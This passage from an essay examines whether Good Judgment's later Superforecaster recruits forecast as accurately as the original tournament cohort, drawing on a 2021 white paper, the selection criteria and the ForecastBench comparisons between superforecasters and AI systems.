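Ideally, the comparison would also use forecasts that people made before seeing anyone else's. Superforecasters discuss questions on the company's private platform. If a recruit says 40%, reads a veteran's argument and changes to 20%, the recruit gets the score for 20%. Scores from the platform would therefore tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

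Departures also complicate the comparison, because the weaker or less committed members of the original cohort may have left first. Those who still forecast have stayed for more than a decade. Recruits could therefore look worse than the remaining original members even if the company now chooses people as well as the project did. Comparing both groups in their first year after selection would avoid this problem, but those years fell at different times, so the questions wouldn't match.

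Research on GJ Open itself has not compared the recruits with the original cohort. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the site's top 500 forecasters by accuracy with its bottom 500 and found that the gap between them persisted over the years. The ranking method probably produced some of that gap, because the study appears to have ranked people on the same scores that it then compared.

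### The company's 2021 white paper

The most detailed published figures on Superforecasters since the tournament come from Karvetski's October 2021 white paper. He used 108 questions that the company had posted over six years on both its private platform and GJ Open. The questions covered elections, economics, COVID-19 and other world events, and stayed open for an average of 214 days. In all, 219 Superforecasters and 14,179 GJ Open users made at least one forecast on them.

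To compare accuracy, Karvetski used only days on which both groups had made new forecasts on the same question, so a forecast that a GJ Open user had made and forgotten didn't hurt the group's score on later days. Counting each question separately, he found 16,358 such days. He averaged each group's scores for each day, then averaged those daily averages. He also used the company's own methods to combine each group's forecasts into a single daily forecast, which he scored.

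| Measure (lower is better) | Superforecasters | GJ Open users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of individual forecasts | 0.166 | 0.259 | 35.9% |
| Brier score of pooled forecasts | 0.146 | 0.195 | 25.1% |
| Miscalibration | 0.014 | 0.068 | 79% |
| Spread of forecasts made on the same day | 0.046 | 0.102 | 55% |

Miscalibration is the average gap between the probabilities people gave and how often the events happened. If events that people rate at 10% happen 10% of the time, the gap is zero. GJ Open users were overconfident. Events they rated close to zero, at 0.4% on average, happened 6.5% of the time. Karvetski found no such pattern among the Superforecasters.

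The Superforecasters' individual forecasts (0.166) also scored better than the GJ Open users' pooled forecasts (0.195), even though pooling cancels out many individual errors. Pooling improved the GJ Open users' score by about 25% but the Superforecasters' by only 12%, perhaps because the Superforecasters disagreed less with each other.

The forecasts the Superforecasters made 30 days before a question resolved were also about as accurate as those GJ Open users made just before it resolved.

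All of this is good evidence that the company's network forecast better than the public on its own site. It doesn't show how the recruits compare with the original cohort, because Karvetski pooled the two groups. He describes the Superforecasters as "many from the original cohort" along with "newly-identified elite forecasters", but doesn't say how many there were of each.

The Superforecasters' average score of 0.166 is consistent with the recruits doing as well as the original cohort, worse or better. If recruits accounted for a fifth of that average, both groups might score 0.166, the originals might score 0.160 and the recruits 0.190, or the originals might score 0.172 and the recruits 0.142. Even recruits at 0.190 would be well ahead of the GJ Open users' 0.259, so the company could truthfully advertise the combined result in all three cases.

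The GJ Open users are also an easy group to beat. Most were casual visitors, and on average they answered fewer than three of the 108 questions, compared with 25 for the Superforecasters. They also made 2.8 forecasts on each question they answered, compared with almost 11. Recruits come from the small minority who have answered at least 100 questions and consistently beaten the crowd, so they would probably have outscored the average user even before getting any help from the company. A harder test would compare the recruits with users who had equally long records but never joined.

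The Superforecasters' advantage is also harder to interpret because they can read each other's reasoning on their private platform. This should make their forecasts more accurate and more alike, so working in a good team may explain some of the accuracy gap and some of the low spread. Karvetski doesn't explain how he classified people who forecast on GJ Open before becoming Superforecasters, so the GJ Open group may include some future recruits.

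The 16,358 daily comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all depend on the same 108 questions. Being right about one long-running question could win the Superforecasters well over a hundred daily comparisons. The large overall gap would probably remain under a more cautious analysis, but a small gap between recruits and originals might not.

### An early count on GJ Open

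The only comparison of original Superforecasters and newcomers on the same site seems to be an early, informal count. Two members of the original cohort picked out 21 of GJ Open's about 18,000 players, including both original Superforecasters and people who had joined the site late.

One of the two counters identified four of the 21 as original Superforecasters and another four as latecomers (account numbers above 10,000). The comment doesn't classify the other 13. Most of the site's first 200 accounts belonged to Superforecasters, so if about 200 of them were on the site, at least 2% made the list, compared with at most 17 of the remaining 17,800 players, or about 0.1%.

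The original cohort looks about twenty times as likely to become Superforecasters, but casual visitors to Good Judgment Open were probably much less likely to answer the 20 questions needed to qualify. We can't compare the groups' success rates without knowing how many people in each answered that many, and nobody reported those numbers.

The commenter thought the four latecomers were probably novices, yet they had matched some of the best original Superforecasters and overtaken others, including the commenter. The minimum was only 20 questions, so some of them may have been lucky. The comment also doesn't say whether the company later hired any of them, so they may not have been recruits. Their records suggest that GJ Open was attracting people good enough to replace members of the original cohort, but they don't show whether the company picked the right ones.

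### How the selection methods differ

Without a direct comparison, the selection methods themselves offer some clues about which group should be better.

| | Original cohort | Recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A list set by the project | Any that the user chooses on GJ Open |
| Period | One season of about nine months | Cumulative, over as many years as it takes |
| Basis | Accuracy rank, or earnings for those in prediction markets | Accuracy, comments, collegiality and compliance with the site's terms |
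| Trial | None | Three months' probation |
| Psychological tests | Taken before the tournament, with results published | No published results |

The project's volunteers could skip questions, but they all chose from the same hundred or so, which made it easier to compare them fairly. GJ Open users can pick questions that improve their average scores, which probably lowers the quality of recruits somewhat. But Atanasov and Himmelstein list people's choice of questions among the possible signs of skill, since good forecasters may know which questions they can add something to.

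Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe a method that could reduce the problem. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates people's ability and the properties of each question at the same time. A good score then counts for more on a question that separates strong forecasters from weak ones than on one that everybody gets right. The company could use this method to compare candidates who answered different questions, but it doesn't mention it in its published criteria.

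The recruits were probably selected on longer records than the original Superforecasters were. Recruits must have answered at least 100 questions, while the project's volunteers answered an average of 48 in the first year. If the questions are independent, luck affects an average over 48 questions about 1.4 times as much as an average over 100. The first Superforecasters may have answered more than the average volunteer, which would narrow the difference. But a cumulative record can include good results from years ago, when the candidate had more time.

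Some of the original cohort qualified through prediction-market earnings, which are a less stable measure than Brier scores, so luck probably played a larger part in their selection. All recruits have to qualify on accuracy scores.

The company's interest in comments and collegiality could lower the recruits' average score but improve their forecasts as a group. If it has ten places and passes over the person with the tenth-best score for a more agreeable candidate, the average will be a little worse. But the group may still forecast better if the agreeable candidate shares information that others use. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's July 2026 post about AI forecasting, calls discussion and updating "essential parts of the Superforecasting process". Someone who forecasts very well alone but ignores colleagues may be less useful to the company than you would expect from their tournament ranking.

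Probation should favour the recruits because it lets the company turn away unsuitable candidates, but it is too short to remove many who were merely lucky.

The company's selectivity may matter less than one might expect. Given the year-to-year correlation of 0.65 in Tetlock's book, the average member of the top 1% one year would be about 1.7 standard deviations better than the mean the next year, and the average member of the top 3% about 1.5 better. Being three times as selective would gain only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The ability of the people who compete could easily matter more, but nobody has compared GJ Open's regular users with the highly educated volunteers who entered the tournament.

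Psychological tests might have helped compare the recruits with the original cohort. The Good Judgment Project tested its volunteers' reasoning ability, political knowledge and thinking style, including how willing they were to consider evidence against their own views. It then chose Superforecasters by their tournament results rather than their test scores, but it published a description of the original cohort based on the tests. If recruits took the same tests, researchers could at least check whether the two groups were similar in traits associated with accuracy.

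Recruits need a longer minimum record and serve a probation, which is reason to expect them to be at least as good as the original cohort. But they can choose which questions to forecast, and the company also gives weight to qualities other than accuracy, so there is also reason to expect them to be slightly less accurate. The sizes of these effects haven't been published, so comparing the methods doesn't clearly favour either group.

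### Superforecasters in other research

Researchers often use Superforecasters as the benchmark for the best human forecasting, so a difference between the recruits and the original cohort would affect what that benchmark means. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, has used Superforecasters in two prominent projects.

One was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, and tried to persuade one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the superforecasters as having "a track record of predictive accuracy over short time horizons". That description fits both the recruits and the original cohort.

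The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. A single median would not show any disagreement between recruits and original Superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and, again treating the superforecasters as one group, found that they and the experts had been about equally accurate overall.

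There may also have been some uncertainty about who counted as a superforecaster. One participant wrote online that they seemed to have been classified as one but weren't really one, and another suspected that the selection hadn't been very strict. These are anecdotes from people who couldn't see how the organisers had classified everyone.

The institute's other project is ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with people. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 39 superforecasters for it and gave each 20 random questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters worked alone for roughly the first half of the nine-day exercise, then could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each received at least $1,000, with bonuses for accuracy.

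Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on a 0-to-1 version of the Brier score. When their scores are doubled to match the usual scale, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.192, compared with 0.242 for a sample of the public and 0.244 for the best AI model they tested. The paper says the superforecasters had strong records on geopolitical questions, but not how they earned the title. The dataset's format gives each person a random identifier and has space for their reasoning, web searches and sources. It has no field for how they became superforecasters, so outsiders can't use it to compare recruits with the original cohort.

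AI systems have improved greatly since then. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

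The parity finding concerns the 39 people who took part, however they got their titles, so the mixed membership doesn't undermine it. Good Judgment disputes the finding on other grounds, but in its reply it treats the participants as its own Superforecasters, so they may have included recruits. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that AI has matched the winners of the original tournament. Including recruits would have made the standard slightly easier or harder for the AI systems to meet, depending on whether recruits are less or more accurate than the original cohort.

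The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. If the share of recruits in that group differed from the share in 2024, a change in the human score could partly reflect who took part. Publishing the number of recruits and original Superforecasters in each round would help readers judge how likely that was.
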